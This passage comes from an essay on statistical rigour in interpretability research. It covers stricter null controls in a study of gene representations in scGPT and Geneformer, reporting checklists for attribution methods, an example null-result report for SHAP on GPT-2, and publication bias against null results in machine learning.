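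*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The study examines how scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, arrange genes in their internal representations. It faces the same problem of distinguishing learned structure from artefacts, although it does not test attribution scores. An AI system based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 proposed and tested 141 hypotheses, using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

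Many experiments tested whether a geometric property helped identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. The weakest comparison shuffled the representations across genes. Stricter ones rewired the graph of neighbouring genes while preserving each gene's number of neighbours, or shuffled the regulatory labels only among pairs with similar joint activity. The table shows four findings, with improvements in AUROC over a baseline.

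| Property | Initial result | Result under a stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in the arrangement of genes | Significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue | Significant in 0 of 24 tests |
| "Diffusion distance" between genes | +0.017, significant in all three tissue datasets | +0.008, no longer significant in two of the three |
| "Bridge curvature" | +0.079 on average, positive in 24 of 24 tests | Passed in 0 of 6 groups |
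| "Finite-state grammar" | +0.112, positive in all 6 groups | Passed in 1 of 6 groups |

About 40 of the 141 hypotheses gave results in the expected direction, and roughly 27 of those passed their main comparison. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest comparison, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every kind of null. At least 15 hypotheses had raw improvements above 0.03 that vanished under strict controls.

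The study gives strong reason not to trust a large effect that has passed only one weak control. But "vanished" here means only that the effect did not exceed the threshold. No equivalence test found it negligible, and the estimate for diffusion distance was still positive, at 0.008. Kendiukhov also notes that the databases of known regulatory pairs are incomplete, which could hide real effects.

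A stricter control is not always better, because it may preserve part of the mechanism under study. When the AI system added more biological annotations to its best result, the raw improvement rose from 0.094 to 0.134, but none of the groups passed, whereas all had passed before. Kendiukhov explains that the annotations overlapped with structure that the null comparisons had kept. Testing many hypotheses can also produce false positives. If each of the 141 hypotheses had a 5% chance of passing by accident, about seven would pass even with no real structure. Requiring results to hold in several tissues should reduce this number, but the adaptive search makes the true error rate hard to calculate.

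### What a report should contain

*The Dead Salmons* asks authors to state the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they will measure error. They should then report the remaining error, with its uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and the results for computational nulls. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

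The checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 is more specific to attribution. Its ten items fall into three groups:

- The question: the model and the output under study; the definition of a feature and any processing of the scores for display; and the baseline.
- The method: how it represents a missing feature; its path or sampling procedure; the axioms it satisfies; and its approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty.
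- The evidence: a randomization test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failures that might apply.

A report of a null result should include how the attribution scores were displayed and whether their signs were kept, because keeping or dropping the signs determined how Integrated Gradients appeared to perform in randomization tests.

An author can fill in every item on a checklist and still leave the reader unable to judge the result. Sarpong and Commey give two short examples of completed checklists. In one, a user explains a credit-risk model with TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees, and 1,000 reference records. The uncertainty entry reads "exact computation; no sampling error". This is true for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. The example also lists the method's infidelity, a measure of error,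 as 0.012, but doesn't include a random attribution's score for comparison.

Lan and colleagues offer guidelines for auditing studies of a network's internal mechanisms. These include running the method on null baselines, evaluating it on random or complete sets of data instead of chosen examples, and reporting negative cases. For activation patching, they recommend using several distributions of prompts. They also propose an online platform for replications, criticisms and partial results, where readers could trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If later work refuted an assumption, the platform would flag the claims that relied on it.

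These proposals concern interpretability findings in general. A report of a null result also needs a positive control and the smallest effect of interest. For the GPT-2 correlation, the main entries could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do averaged SHAP scores predict the direction in which features move GPT-2's output? |
| Features | 116 SAE features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, at the last token |
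| What the scores explain | The output of a linear sentiment probe, relative to the average of 100 sentences |
| Intervention and readout | Adding to one feature's activation; the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful" |
| Positive control | The readout moved in the expected direction for 77% of deleted words and 70% of inserted ones |
| Result | Rank correlation −0.054, 95% interval about −0.23 to 0.13 |
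| Smallest effect of interest | None chosen in advance; the data exclude correlations beyond about ±0.21 |
| Number of tests | Eight for this probe, of which four were distinct |
| Known problems | The scores and effects concern different outputs, and averaging cancels much of the scores' sign |
| Scope | One model, layer, SAE and task |

Writing "SHAP scores are unrelated to the direction of a feature's causal effect (ρ = −0.054, q = 0.563)" would overclaim from this result. That sentence treats a non-significant result as proof of no relationship and generalizes from one experiment to SHAP as a whole.

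The following sentence reports a null result in enough detail for a reader to tell what the experiment ruled out: "Across 116 features in one layer of GPT-2 Small, we detected no correlation between averaged SHAP scores for a sentiment probe and the direction of steering effects (ρ = −0.054, 95% interval −0.23 to 0.13), so a weak correlation in either direction remains possible."

### How null results fare in publication

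Careful reporting does little good if the results stay unpublished. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers use better performance as a substitute for scientific value. Researchers therefore abandon methods that do not beat the best existing ones, and others waste time and computing power trying the same ideas. Karl and colleagues think failures of established methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. If this is true of attribution research, the published record will contain many failure results for well-known methods such as Guided Backpropagation and few null results for methods that never became known.

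One objection is that a method may have failed only because of a programming error or poor tuning. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings or selected datasets, so both kinds of result need careful experiments. This reply is right but incomplete, because they define a negative result as a failure to show significantly better performance, which includes inconclusive experiments. A journal that welcomed such results would still need to ask for intervals and positive controls.

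One proposal is a two-stage review, in which reviewers would first judge the idea and the experimental design without seeing the results, then check the complete paper. With a *registered report*, the journal also commits to publication before anyone knows the outcome. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara et al., 2025) reports that this format substantially increased the proportion of null findings in some psychology journals. The two-stage review would reduce reviewers' bias, but authors who had already run their experiments could still choose not to submit null results.

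Curry and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 2% of articles on prognostic markers or animal models of stroke reported null findings. They also acknowledge that some critics see no evidence of such underreporting in many fields, while others argue that further research eventually exposes many false positives. Registered reports do not suit every kind of study, and Karl and colleagues report that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning.

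Researchers report more success in publishing null results than the publication figures suggest. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers across disciplines for the publisher Springer Nature. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of their report, covers 2,119 people who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results. Of these, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent such paper and 37% said it had been rejected. Among researchers who thought null results important to share but had not tried to share theirs, 69% expected journals to reject them.

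The survey has no comparable figure for positive results, so the 58% does not show whether journals treat null results fairly. People probably submit only their most convincing null results, and some respondents said they tried several journals before one accepted their paper. *The benefits of sharing null results*, another chapter, reports that 72% of respondents who had published a null result had a positive outcome and 20% a negative one. The chapter notes that people who value null results may have been more likely to answer the survey.

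Machine-learning researchers can also publish null results outside journals. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a blog post that SAEs had failed to outperform simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and that the team would give SAE research a lower priority. The post reached other researchers quickly, but most authors can't expect as many readers for a blog post as a well-known team can.

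### Costs and limits

*The Dead Salmons* argues that following its recommendations need not take much compute. Methods that explain an already trained network do not require retraining it, and experimenters can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. Some computational nulls take a single run of the network or less. Comparisons take much more compute when each one requires training something new, such as an SAE for every random network.

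Equivalence tests can also require large samples, because halving the equivalence bound roughly quadruples the sample size needed. For activation patching on a large model, this may require thousands of additional runs. When that is impractical, researchers can still report the confidence interval and call the result inconclusive.

None of these practices prevents researchers from choosing a question that favours their preferred explanation. *The Dead Salmons* requires them only to disclose the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their platform would also need many active users before it could improve anything.
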